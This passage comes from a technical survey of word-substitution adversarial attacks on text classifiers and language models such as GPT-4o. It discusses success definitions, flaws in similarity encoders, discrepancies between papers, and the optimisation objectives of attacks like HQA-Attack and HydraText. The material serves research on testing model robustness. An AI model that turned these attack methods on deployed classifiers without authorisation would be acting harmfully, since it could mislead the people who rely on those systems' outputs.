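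A definition based on repeated answers would reduce this problem. The following is a proposal, not an established standard. Ask the victim N times about each text, and let p(c | x) be the share of the N answers to x that name the label c. Then x' is an adversarial example if

p(y | x) ≥ τ and p(c | x') ≥ τ for some label c ≠ y,

where the threshold τ is greater than one half, so that only one label can reach it. If the victim always repeats its answer, this reduces to f(x') ≠ f(x) = y.

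With N = 20 and τ = 0.7, which is close to the agreement Tramèr and colleagues required of people, at least 14 of the 20 answers must be the same wrong label. In the 90–10 example, this practically never happens by chance. An altered text with a 50–50 split would still pass about 6% of the time, so an attacker who tests many candidates should recheck the final one with fresh answers.

Repeating queries reduces the number of texts that can be tested. At 20 answers per text, a limit of 1,000 queries covers 50 texts. One compromise is to get a single answer per text during the search, then apply the full test only to the most similar texts found, moving to the next whenever one fails.

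A language model's answer may also contain none of the permitted labels. Wang and colleagues describe a model that has to choose from sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise, but answers "Happy". For language models, they require only that the answers to the original and altered texts differ. A change from "Joy" to "Happy" would meet a literal reading of that condition, although both words describe the same emotion.

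Under the repeated-answer definition, "Happy" would count towards N but not towards any label, unless the researcher had decided beforehand to treat it as "Joy". If a substitution makes the model stop giving valid labels, researchers could count that separately as a different kind of failure.

### Texts with several labels

Some classifiers can give a text more than one label. Wang and colleagues mention a sentence that such a classifier labels joy, surprise and love. The condition f(x') ≠ f(x) would then compare two sets of labels, and losing one of the three labels would satisfy it just as losing all three would.

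Wang and colleagues instead measure the share of the original labels that disappear. If Y is the set of labels that the victim gives to the original and Y' the set it gives to the altered text, the score for one text is

1 − |Y ∩ Y'| / |Y|,

where |Y| is the number of labels in Y and Y ∩ Y' contains the labels common to both sets. If joy, surprise and love become surprise and anger, one of the three original labels remains and the score is 2/3. The overall result is the average over all texts. When the victim gives exactly one label each time, the score is 0 or 1 and the average is the ordinary success rate.

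Added labels do not affect the score. If the prediction changes from joy to joy and anger, the score is 0 because no label has disappeared, although "anger" may be a serious mistake. The score also compares the victim's new labels with its old ones, not with the gold labels, so it measures a change of prediction whether or not the original prediction was right. Wang and colleagues could hardly have required a correct original prediction in some of their tests, in which classifiers trained to name emotions received film reviews with gold labels on a five-grade scale from very negative to very positive.

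The attack groups a victim model's labels into three broad clusters, trains a substitute classifier on those clusters and attacks the substitute. With one query per text, it removed between 29% and 53% of the original labels on average, depending on the dataset and the victim. Against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave one label per text, it changed the answer for about 46% of short messages labelled by emotion. This rose to 69% when the attack could submit five altered texts and only one had to succeed. Some of that increase could be chance, because a model that samples its answers may change them from one query to the next.

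The 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues uses the older condition, with one correct label per text from a fixed list, even when the victim is GPT-4o. Their success rates therefore count texts for which the model stopped giving the correct label, while those of Wang and colleagues count all changed answers, even if the first answer was wrong.

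## Measuring how similar two sentences are

Once the synonym sets and the victim model are fixed, the choice of similarity measure decides which adversarial example is the optimum.

### The Universal Sentence Encoder

The Universal Sentence Encoder lowercases the text and splits it into words and punctuation marks before computing a sentence vector. The more accurate of its two versions then adds up the word vectors and divides the sum by the square root of the sentence's length. This keeps long sentences from getting larger vectors, but does not affect the cosine that attacks use as their score.

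Cer and colleagues themselves convert the cosine into a score based on the angle between the two vectors u and v:

sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos(u, v)) / π.

This gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 0 for opposite vectors. They found that it worked better on average than the plain cosine. The three candidates in the earlier example, with cosines of 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, would score 0.91, 0.80 and 0.70. Their order stays the same because a smaller angle gives a higher score under both formulas, so switching between them can't change the optimum.

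The encoder's training determines which sentences it treats as similar. Cer and colleagues trained it on three tasks at once. The first links sentences to their neighbours in running text, and the second links a conversational message to its reply. The text for these two tasks came from Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. The third task uses SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

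The first two tasks have the same drawback as learning word vectors from context, because "I loved the ending" and "I hated the ending" fit into much the same reviews and conversations. The contradictory sentence pairs in SNLI counteract this, but they are only part of the training.

Cer and colleagues compared the scores with human similarity ratings for 1,379 pairs of sentences. The correlation was 0.78 for the more accurate version and 0.72 for the faster one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a good result for ordinary sentence pairs, which vary in how closely they are related. The texts compared in a word-substitution attack share most of their words, and a measure that separates related sentences from unrelated ones may still rank these near-copies badly.

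### Other measures and other winners

A simpler measure averages the word vectors of each text. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, average counter-fitted vectors and take the straight-line distance between the two averages. If one word w in a text of n words becomes w', the average moves by

‖v(w') − v(w)‖ / n,

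where v(w) is the vector of w. The rest of the sentence affects this distance only through its length.

Word mover's distance treats each text as n equal weights placed at the positions of its word vectors. It is the smallest possible total of weight times distance when moving one text's weights onto the other's. For a single substitution, this gives the same value as the formula above. The two measures can differ when several words change, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average but usually still add to word mover's distance. Both measures use one vector per spelling, so neither reflects whether a synonym has the right sense for the sentence.

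BERTScore uses BERT to give each word a vector that depends on its context. It compares every word of one text with every word of the other and averages the best matches. BLEURT is a BERT model trained further on human ratings of sentence pairs, and it outputs a score directly.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) proposed the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE) in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They trained more than 40 small text classifiers on labelled datasets and kept seven, whose tasks include detecting sentiment, emotion and whether one sentence follows from another. Each classifier turns a text into a vector, and SPE averages the seven vectors. The similarity score is again a cosine, taken between the two sentences' averaged vectors. A sentiment classifier has to separate "good" from "bad", so its vectors for the two words should point in different directions.

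Herel and colleagues compared the two encoders on variants of "This movie is so good":

| Replacement for "good" | Universal Sentence Encoder | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| tasty | 0.89 | 0.95 |

If both replacements were candidates and both changed the victim classifier's prediction, the optimum would be "bad" under the Universal Sentence Encoder and "tasty" under SPE. "Tasty" is an odd word for a film, but it is still praise. Counter-fitted synonym lists would probably exclude "bad", so this mistake is unlikely in HQA-Attack. But the lists do contain many loosely related words, which the encoder also has to rank.

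No measure is best on every kind of text. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, tested how well the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore separate sentence pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. The test statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-meaning pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

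| Test pairs | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| Questions edited to share most words but differ in meaning | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms substituted | 0.635 | 0.710 |

The Universal Sentence Encoder did well on ordinary questions but was not far above guessing on texts that resemble the output of an attack. BERTScore did somewhat better on these texts, but still poorly.

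### The effect of length

A text's length also affects its score. Suppose an encoder simply adds up word vectors, every neutral word has the vector (1, 0), and replacing the one word that carries the verdict changes its vector from (0, 1) to (0, −1). The text vectors are then (n − 1, 1) and (n − 1, −1), and their cosine is

((n − 1)² − 1) / ((n − 1)² + 1).

The similarity score is 0.88 for a text of five words, 0.994 for 20 words and 0.99996 for 215 words. The swap completely reverses the verdict each time, but in a long text it barely lowers the score. Real encoders are more complicated than this, but Morris also notes that a single swap affects the score less as the input gets longer.

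HQA-Attack's results are consistent with this. Against BERT, with 1,000 queries per text, Liu and colleagues report a mean similarity of 54.2% on SNLI's short sentences, 74.2% on short film reviews (the MR dataset) and 89.2% on long film reviews (IMDB). These datasets differ in more than length, because the attack also changed a smaller share of the words in longer texts: 16.0% on SNLI, 11.1% on MR and 3.6% on IMDB.

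HQA-Attack still changed more words in longer texts. Guo and colleagues give average lengths of 20 words for MR and 215 for IMDB. At those lengths, the attack changed about two words in an MR review and about eight in an IMDB review, yet the IMDB reviews scored higher on similarity. The encoder's score therefore seems to depend more on the share of words changed than on the number. Results on AG's News support this, since its news items are about twice as long as MR reviews but had almost the same share of changed words (11.0%) and almost the same similarity (73.8%). The relation is loose, though, since the attack changed only 5.6% of the words in Yahoo questions but similarity was just 76.4%.

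Eight word replacements in a long review might all be harmless, or one might be in the sentence that gives the reviewer's verdict. A high average similarity score on IMDB is therefore weaker evidence of preserved meaning than the same average on MR, where the reviews are shorter.

One remedy is to compare only the words near each substitution, so that the rest of a long text can't dilute the change. TextFooler uses a window of 15 words. TextAttack, a library that reimplements published attacks, uses the same window in its version of TextFooler, but it skips the similarity check for texts shorter than the window. It also compares each new text with the previous altered version instead of the original, so small changes in meaning can add up without any single step failing the check. A window may also cut off context that the encoder needs. Morris encoded whole texts because both similarity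 models were trained on whole inputs.

### Scores from different papers

Two papers tested HQA-Attack on BERT and got very different similarities. The table compares the results of Liu and colleagues with those of Guo and colleagues, using the largest query budget in Guo and colleagues' tables for each dataset.

| Dataset | Liu: queries | Liu: words changed | Liu: similarity | Guo: queries | Guo: words changed | Guo: similarity |
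|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1,000 | 11.1% | 0.742 | 150 | 14.4% | 0.874 |
| AG's News | 1,000 | 11.0% | 0.738 | 300 | 14.9% | 0.865 |
| Yelp | 1,000 | 6.8% | 0.819 | 600 | 12.9% | 0.900 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 3.6% | 0.892 | 1,000 | 10.1% | 0.929 |

The query budget can't explain why Guo and colleagues report higher similarity scores than Liu and colleagues. Extra queries let an attack find more similar texts, but Guo and colleagues used fewer queries on three datasets and the same number on IMDB. They also changed more words on all four datasets. Even with only 50 queries and 25% of the words changed on MR, they report a similarity of 0.761, higher than Liu and colleagues obtained by changing 11%.

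The two experiments differ in several ways, but the cause of the gap is unclear. Guo and colleagues took their BERT models from TextAttack, while Liu and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers. One paper used 500 texts per dataset and the other used 1,000. A different victim model could explain why the attack needed to change more words, but not, by itself, why texts with more changes scored higher. Both papers describe their measure as cosine similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, but that encoder exists in more than one version.

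A small difference in code could produce a gap of this size. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the original TextFooler program mistakenly computed similarity from the angle without dividing by π. If the angle between two sentence vectors is 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the cosine is 0.88, the formula of Cer and colleagues gives 0.84, and TextFooler's formula gives 0.50. This only illustrates how such a gap could arise, as there is no evidence that HQA-Attack contains the same error.

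The missing division has made one comparison misleading. Morris describes TextFooler's threshold of 0.5 as lower than the 0.8 that another attack requires. But if TextAttack's account of the code is right, TextFooler's 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.88 and is stricter. Similarities are therefore comparable between attacks only when the same researchers computed them with the same encoder, formula and texts.

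### Texts that fool the similarity model

The similarity model is a neural network, and an attacker can fool it just as they can fool the victim. Morris distinguishes two cases:

- A first-order adversarial example fools the victim model, and the similarity model is right that its meaning is close to the original.
- A second-order adversarial example fools the similarity model, which gives a high score although the meaning has changed. The victim's label may or may not change.

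In one of Morris's examples, the victim model classifies whether a sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side." It correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" does. The attack changes this to "Two women are standing down", and the victim correctly predicts that the new sentence contradicts the one about the bearded men. The cosine between the old and new sentences is 0.93. An attack that accepts any cosine above 0.8 would count the victim's new prediction as an error, when the actual error is the encoder's high similarity score for two sentences with different meanings.

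To measure how common such errors are, Morris built an attack on the similarity models themselves. It replaces at least three words of a text with antonyms from WordNet and succeeds if the similarity stays above a threshold. A second attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms and succeeds if it changes the classifier's prediction while staying above the same threshold. Both attacks use GPT-2, a language model, to reject words that are much less likely in context than the ones they replace.

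A good similarity model should let many synonym attacks through before it lets through many antonym attacks. Morris therefore ran both at a range of thresholds and plotted the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack. The score, called ACCS, is the area under this curve divided by the product of the two highest success rates. In Morris's worked example, the area is 0.105 and the highest success rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5. A model that lets all the antonym texts through at the same threshold scores 0. Because the curve covers many thresholds, it can be used to compare two models whose similarity scores are on different scales.

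Morris tested the two similarity models on 100 texts from each of three datasets, with three victim models per dataset. The table gives the range of ACCS across the three victims.

| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.678–0.730 | 0.569–0.590 |
| SST-2 (film-review phrases) | 0.423–0.511 | 0.290–0.407 |
| MR | 0.383–0.466 | 0.382–0.448 |

The Universal Sentence Encoder scored higher in all nine comparisons, although one of the differences on MR was only 0.001. This reverses the result on the edited SNLI sentences, where BERTScore did better. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better at judging changes of one or two words and the Universal Sentence Encoder at judging larger ones. The antonym attack always changed at least three words, which would have favoured the Universal Sentence Encoder. HQA-Attack changes about two words in a short review, so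 the ranking may not hold for it.

Morris found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any threshold, and took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real errors by the victim model. This is weak evidence, because the two attacks differ in which words they may use, how many they must change and how they search. Their success rates therefore don't show what share of a synonym attack's results keep the original meaning. Morris also treats WordNet synonyms as safe, whereas Chiang and Lee found that most of the WordNet replacements made by the PWWS attack had the wrong sense.

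In one film review that Morris prints, the synonym attack replaced "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror", and the altered review had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. The antonym attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", yet the similarity was 0.92, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept both versions.

### Maximising a flawed score

Using a similarity score as a threshold lets some errors through, but maximising the score selects for them. Each candidate's score is its true similarity plus an error, so the highest-scoring candidate tends to have a large positive error.

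A search that compares more candidates finds more of the encoder's errors as well as more good texts. Suppose readers would rate one adversarial example at 0.8, and the encoder gives it the same score. Suppose also that readers would rate the other adversarial examples at only 0.6, and that the encoder's errors on these are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each of these texts has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 0.8. The chance that at least one does is 21% with 10 texts and 90% with 100. Errors on near-identical texts are probably not independent, so the real effect may be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

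Requiring the victim classifier's prediction to change makes the encoder's task harder, because candidates whose meaning has changed are more likely to meet that requirement. For example, a two-label classifier might be attacked with 1,000 candidates, 100 of which have changed so much in meaning that readers would switch labels. If the classifier mislabels 10% of all texts, its prediction changes on 90 of the 900 candidates that kept their meaning and on 90 of the other 100, so half of the texts that meet the requirement have kept their meaning. If it mislabels only 1%, its prediction changes on 9 of the 900 and 99 of the 100, so 92% of the texts that meet the requirement have changed meaning. As classifiers improve, an attack depends more on the encoder to find the few candidates that the classifier mislabels.

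HQA-Attack uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to choose its texts, and Liu and colleagues report the same encoder's scores as evidence of quality. If the encoder wrongly rates a text at 0.93, the attack is more likely to select it, and the mistake then raises the reported average. An independent measure would at least make different mistakes. The attack by Guo and colleagues has the same overlap between selection and evaluation, although it also uses fluency and the number of changed words to choose texts.

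The GPT-4o labels that Guo and colleagues collected partly test whether attacks with higher similarity scores produce more texts that keep their gold label. With the smallest query budgets, their own attack reached a similarity of 0.848 on MR, against 0.794 for TextHoaxer, an earlier hard-label attack, but GPT-4o gave the gold label to almost the same share of texts from each (66.2% and 66.1%). On AG's News, the genetic attack by Maheshwary and colleagues had a lower similarity than HQA-Attack (0.669 against 0.718), but GPT-4o gave the gold label to more of its texts (79.0% against 73.2%). The attack by Guo and colleagues came first on both measures on both datasets, so the encoder's scores carry some information, but a higher score did not reliably mean that more texts kept their label.

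### Replacing the encoder

Herel and colleagues tested whether a different encoder would let fewer bad examples through. They ran TextFooler against versions of RoBERTa on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, BERTScore or SPE as the similarity filter. For each combination of dataset and filter, five fluent English speakers rated 100 of the successful examples. They scored from 1 to 4 whether the original and altered texts had similar meanings, ignoring typos and grammar. An example passed if its average score was at least 2.5.

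Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the estimated rate after removing examples that failed with the readers.

| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 64.2% → 18.6% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.8% → 37.5% | 65.6% → 45.9% |
| Short film reviews | 96.4% → 41.5% | 92.7% → 38.9% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
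| Yelp reviews | 90.5% → 7.2% | 89.8% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |

Herel and colleagues say that up to 70% of the examples should be discarded. Their figures for Yelp imply a higher share. The success rate there fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, which means that readers rejected about 92% of the apparent successes. Yelp reviews were by far the longest texts in the experiment, and a filter that barely responds to single changes in long texts would produce this pattern. Longer texts also give an attack more words to replace badly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

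SPE gave the highest rate after the readers' check on all four datasets, but the comparison somewhat favours it. Herel and colleagues trained some of its classifiers on Yelp reviews and on phrases from film reviews, so SPE had already learned which words matter for two of the four tasks. The tweets are a better test because none of the seven classifiers learned to detect hate speech or offensive language. SPE's lead on the tweets was smaller than on Yelp.

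The filters' thresholds also matter, because a strict threshold on a poor encoder can give better examples than a loose threshold on a good one, though it finds fewer. Herel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the revised TextFooler, which has stricter filters. On short film reviews, it succeeded on only 0.3% of texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder and on 12.6% with SPE. The readers accepted nearly all of the SPE examples (11.8% of texts). SPE therefore found many more acceptable examples under these settings, although a threshold can be stricter for one encoder than for another.

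An encoder built from classifiers also changes what an attack finds. SPE gives two texts a high similarity score when its own classifiers respond to them similarly, so an attack that maximises this score looks for substitutions that change the victim's label but barely change those classifiers' responses. If the victim and SPE's classifiers share a mistake because their training data was similar, the attack would tend to miss it.

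## The optimisation problem and its alternatives

The synonym sets, the condition on the label and the similarity measure together give the full problem. For an original text x of n words that the victim model f labels correctly, the optimum is

x* = argmax Sim(x, x') over all x' in S(w_1) × S(w_2) × … × S(w_n), subject to f(x') ≠ f(x) = y.

The optimum x* has similarity s* = Sim(x, x*) to the original sentence x. This is the highest similarity, as measured by the encoder, that an attacker can achieve while still changing the label.

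### A worked example

Suppose a victim classifier adds up a weight for each word of a film review and predicts "positive" if the total is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The original review is "A charming film with a slight plot", and its gold label is positive. Three of its words have synonyms, and substituting each synonym lowers the similarity to the original by a fixed amount. All the numbers are invented.

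| Position | Choice | Weight | Loss of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | charming | +2.0 | 0 |
| | pleasant | +1.2 | 0.04 |
| | quaint | +0.5 | 0.10 |
| film | film | 0 | 0 |
| | movie | −0.3 | 0.01 |
| slight | slight | −1.0 | 0 |
| | thin | −1.6 | 0.05 |
| | flimsy | −2.3 | 0.12 |

The other four words have a weight of 0 and no synonyms. The original sentence's total is 2.0 + 0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the classifier labels it correctly. A candidate's similarity is 1 minus the sum of its words' losses.

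There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 candidates. Each cell below gives a candidate's total weight, followed by its similarity in brackets.

| | slight plot | thin plot | flimsy plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming film | 1.0 (1.00) | 0.4 (0.95) | −0.3 (0.88) |
| charming movie | 0.7 (0.99) | 0.1 (0.94) | −0.6 (0.87) |
| pleasant film | 0.2 (0.96) | −0.4 (0.91) | −1.1 (0.84) |
| pleasant movie | **−0.1 (0.95)** | −0.7 (0.90) | −1.4 (0.83) |
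| quaint film | −0.5 (0.90) | −1.1 (0.85) | −1.8 (0.78) |
| quaint movie | −0.8 (0.89) | −1.4 (0.84) | −2.1 (0.77) |

Thirteen candidates have a negative total and are therefore adversarial examples. The most similar of them is "A pleasant movie with a slight plot", so s* = 0.95. Substituting only "pleasant" lowers the total to 0.2, which is still positive, and also substituting "movie" lowers it to −0.1. "A charming film with a thin plot" also has a similarity of 0.95, but its total is 0.4, so it keeps the positive label.

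Two single replacements also change the label: "quaint" for "charming", with a similarity of 0.90, and "flimsy" for "slight", with 0.88. Both give lower similarity than the optimum, which changes two words. Maheshwary and colleagues write that solving their version of the problem yields an adversarial text with minimal perturbation. The example shows that this is true only if "minimal" refers to lost similarity and not to the number of changed words.

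In real classifiers and encoders, the effect of replacing one word depends on the other words in the text, so an attacker can't work out the optimum from a table of single-word replacements like the one above.

### Building the condition into the score

Many search methods rank texts by a single number, so they need a score that covers both the similarity and the condition on the label. Maheshwary and colleagues rewrite the problem as maximising

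Sim(x, x') + δ(x'),

where δ(x') is 0 if the victim's label changes and −∞ if it does not. An adversarial example keeps its similarity as its score, and every other candidate scores −∞. The highest score therefore belongs to x*, and the two versions have the same solution whenever an adversarial example exists. If none exists, every candidate scores −∞.

A finite penalty also works if it is large enough. In the example, subtracting 0.03 from every candidate that keeps the positive label gives the original a score of 0.97, which is still higher than the optimum's 0.95. The penalty must exceed 0.05 for the optimum to score highest. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so a penalty above 2 is large enough for every text.

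Liu and colleagues multiply instead of adding. At two steps of HQA-Attack, they rank texts by

Sim(x, x') × C(x'),

where C(x') is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. An adversarial example again keeps its similarity as its score, but every other candidate now scores 0. In the example, the optimum scores 0.95 and the original scores 0, so the product picks the right text.

Maximising the product has the same solutions as the original problem only if s* is positive. If the most similar adversarial example had a cosine of −0.1, every candidate with an unchanged label would score higher, at 0. If s* were exactly 0, that example would tie with all of those candidates.

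Liu and colleagues give the range of similarity as 0 to 1, but a cosine can be as low as −1. The difference could matter at the start of an attack, though it hardly matters at the end, when most of the original words have been restored. When they attacked WordCNN on short film reviews, the texts produced by the random first substitutions had a mean similarity of only 18.2%, so some may well have had negative cosines.

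The product would fail with a distance-based measure. To keep a text close, an attacker would maximise the negative of the distance, which is never positive, so an unchanged label would always score at least as well as a changed one. With cosines, ranking by (1 + Sim) × C solves the problem for any similarity above −1. The angle-based formula of Cer and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1, also solves it.

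Liu and colleagues' pseudocode for restoring original words doesn't use the product. It sorts the texts by similarity and queries the victim with each in turn until the label changes. This finds the most similar adversarial text on the list, even if its cosine is negative. It can also use fewer queries, because computing the product requires the victim's label for every text.

Another step of HQA-Attack samples five synonyms for one word and keeps the one with the highest product. If none of the five changes the label, all the products are 0 and the synonyms tie. The HQA-Attack paper states that the chosen word keeps the text adversarial, but this holds only if at least one of the five changes the label.

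### No solution, or several

The number of candidates is finite, so an optimum exists whenever at least one of them changes the label. But there may be no such candidate. If the synonym lists had contained nothing for "charming" and only "thin" for "slight", the example would have four candidates, with totals of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. All four totals are positive, so the problem would have no solution.

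An attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. HQA-Attack starts with random substitutions and stops without a result if they don't change the label. Maheshwary and colleagues replace at most 30% of the words at this stage, which would be two of the seven words in the example. If the program happened to choose "movie" and "thin", the total would be 0.1 and the attack would fail, although there are 13 adversarial examples.

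Results from Guo and colleagues show that such failures are common when queries are scarce. Against BERT on AG's News, the hard-label attacks they compared succeeded on 78.0% of items with 100 queries per item and 87.7% with 300. About one item in ten therefore had an adversarial example that the attacks missed with the smaller budget.

There may also be several optima. If substituting "movie" lowered the similarity by 0.05 instead of 0.01, "pleasant movie, slight plot" and "pleasant film, thin plot" would tie at 0.91. Liu and colleagues refer to the adversarial example with the highest similarity as if there were always only one. In a tie, "argmax" stands for a set of texts, and any of them is a correct answer.

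Exact ties in similarity scores should be rare with a 512-dimensional sentence vector, but a simpler measure can produce them regularly. If the measure averages word vectors and a review contains "good" twice, replacing either "good" with a given word produces the same score.

### Searches that change one word at a time

Listing all the candidates works for the example, but real texts have too many to list. Attacks therefore usually start from some adversarial example and improve it in small steps. Suppose a search changes one word at a time, always takes the text most similar to the original that still has the negative label, and stops when no single change improves the similarity.

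This search can stop at four different texts:

- "pleasant movie, slight plot", at 0.95;
- "pleasant film, thin plot", at 0.91;
- "quaint film, slight plot", at 0.90;
- "charming film, flimsy plot", at 0.88.

At a similarity of 0.91, for example, restoring "charming" or "slight" would make the classifier label the review positive again, and every other single change lowers the similarity. To reach the optimum, the search would have to replace "film" with "movie" and restore "slight" in the same step.

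Of the 13 possible starting points, six lead to the optimum and seven lead to one of the other three texts. Six of those seven contain "film". They fail because replacing "film" with "movie" always lowers the similarity by 0.01, and the search accepts only improvements. The seventh, "charming movie, flimsy plot", fails because the best single change restores "film" and leaves the search at a similarity of 0.88.

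Maheshwary and colleagues warn that their own genetic algorithm can settle on local optima when the search space is large. Guo and colleagues criticise earlier attacks in general on similar grounds. These attacks choose the word at one position and then move to the next without going back, which can rule out good combinations, so Guo and colleagues sample combinations instead.

### Accepting any text above a threshold

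A common alternative drops the maximisation. Li and colleagues call an altered text a valid adversarial example if

f(x') ≠ y and Sim(x, x') ≥ ε,

where ε is a minimum similarity, which they set to 0.84. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses an upper limit on a distance between the two texts, as a stand-in for changes too small for people to notice. Morris and colleagues generalise this into a goal, such as any wrong label, plus a list of conditions on the altered text, each of which it either meets or fails.

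In the example, a threshold of 0.84 admits 10 of the 13 adversarial examples. At 0.90 there are four, which all count as equally good: the optimum, "pleasant film, thin plot", "pleasant movie, thin plot" and "quaint film, slight plot". At 0.96 there are none, because every candidate that similar to the original keeps the positive label.

The value of s* settles the threshold problem for every ε. If ε is at most s*, then x* itself is a solution. If ε is greater than s*, any solution would be an adversarial example more similar to the original than x*, which is impossible by the definition of x*. So

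a solution exists for the threshold ε exactly when ε ≤ s*.

If we knew s* for every text in a dataset, we could therefore calculate the highest possible attack success rate at any similarity threshold. Suppose four texts have s* values of 0.97, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.86, and a fifth has no adversarial example. The highest possible success rate is then 80% at a threshold of 0.84, 60% at 0.90 and 20% at 0.96.

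A single threshold gives much less information, since success at 0.84 shows only that s* lies between 0.84 and 1. Exact answers at several thresholds can determine s*, because each answer can halve the remaining range. If similarities lie between 0 and 1 and have two decimal places, seven well-chosen thresholds are enough to find s* or to show that the text has no adversarial example.

In practice, an attack finds only a lower bound on s*. In the example, a search that stops at 0.90 proves that the threshold problem has a solution for every ε up to 0.90, but it leaves higher thresholds undecided. If a researcher applied a threshold of 0.92, the attack would count as a failure and the classifier would look more robust than it is.

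Reported success rates also depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's conditions on meaning and grammar, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. In its original paper, TextFooler had a higher success rate than the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but it also allowed a greater distance between old and new words. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same conditions, the genetic search succeeded more often.

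### Counting changed words

An attacker can also look for the adversarial example with the fewest changed words. In the example, "quaint film, slight plot" and "charming film, flimsy plot" tie with one changed word each, although their similarities are 0.90 and 0.88. The adversarial example with the highest similarity changes two words, so this criterion excludes it.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, instead limit the share of words changed and accept any change of label within that limit. Li and colleagues add such a limit to their similarity threshold, allowing attacks to change up to 30% of the words in AG's News items and 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews. In the seven-word example, one change is already 14% of the text, so a 10% limit would forbid all substitutions, while a 30% limit would allow two.

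Nine of the 13 adversarial examples change at most two words, and their similarities range from 0.78 to 0.95. A limit of two changes allows "quaint film, flimsy plot", with a similarity of 0.78, but excludes "pleasant movie, thin plot", which has a similarity of 0.90 but changes three words. Under this limit, replacing "film" with "movie" counts as much as replacing "slight" with "flimsy".

Published results also show that the share of words changed is an imperfect guide to sentence similarity. Liu and colleagues attacked Google's commercial classifier with 100 film reviews, using at most 350 queries per review. HQA-Attack and the earlier attack TextHoaxer changed almost the same share of words (7.1% and 7.2% respectively), but their mean similarities were 81.8% and 76.1%. When they attacked T5, a language model, on Yahoo questions, HQA-Attack changed more words than TextHoaxer (10.4% against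 7.7%) but had higher similarity (69.0% against 64.7%).

Counting the words that differ between two texts has the advantage of needing no encoder. Two researchers will always get the same count, whereas similarity scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### Making the wrong label as probable as possible

An attacker with score access can aim for the highest probability of a wrong label within a limit on the number of changes. Lei and colleagues pose a problem of this kind. To apply it to the example, suppose the classifier turns its total t into a probability of "negative" with the standard formula

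p = 1 / (1 + e^t).

The original then has a 27% probability of being negative. If the attacker may change one word, the best choice is "quaint", which raises the probability to 62%. With two changes, the best choice is "quaint film, flimsy plot", which has a probability of 86% and a similarity of 0.78. With three, it is "quaint movie, flimsy plot", which has a probability of 89% and a similarity of 0.77, the lowest of all 18 candidates.

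Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, illustrate this effect on four IMDB reviews with BERT as the victim model. As a greedy attack increased the probability of a wrong label, it changed more words, and similarity to the original review fell quickly. The attack's goal does not require it to stop once the label has changed.

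But a high probability of the wrong label can be useful. The optimum in the example has only a 52.5% probability of being negative, so a small change to the classifier could restore the correct label. Maximising similarity tends to produce examples that only just change the prediction. An attacker who wants an example that also works on a retrained version of the classifier might prefer the text with an 86% probability.

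### Several objectives at once

HydraText, the attack that Liu, Lu and colleagues propose, pursues three objectives:

- f₁ measures how well the text fools the victim;
- f₂ is minus the number of changed words;
- f₃ is the cosine similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

With score access, f₁ is 1 once the label has changed, and before that it is 1 minus the probability of the original label. The cap at 1 treats all adversarial examples as equally good at fooling the victim, so the attack gains nothing by lowering the original label's probability further. With hard-label access, f₁ is infinite once the label has changed, and before that it equals the number of changed words. This count was chosen because texts with more changes tend to be closer to the decision boundary.

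Similarity ranks below the other two objectives, f₁ and f₂. One text beats another if it is at least as good on f₁ and f₂ and strictly better on one of them. Similarity is used only to break ties, when two texts are equal on both. The attack keeps a set of texts in which none beats another, with at most one text for each number of changed words. If the set contains an adversarial example, it contains only one, and the attack returns it.

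In the example, a complete search would leave two texts in the set, the original and "quaint film, slight plot". The "quaint" text ties with "charming film, flimsy plot" on f₁ and f₂ but has a higher similarity, 0.90 against 0.88. "Pleasant movie, slight plot" has a similarity of 0.95, but HydraText discards it without comparing similarities because the "quaint" text also changes the label and does so with fewer word changes.

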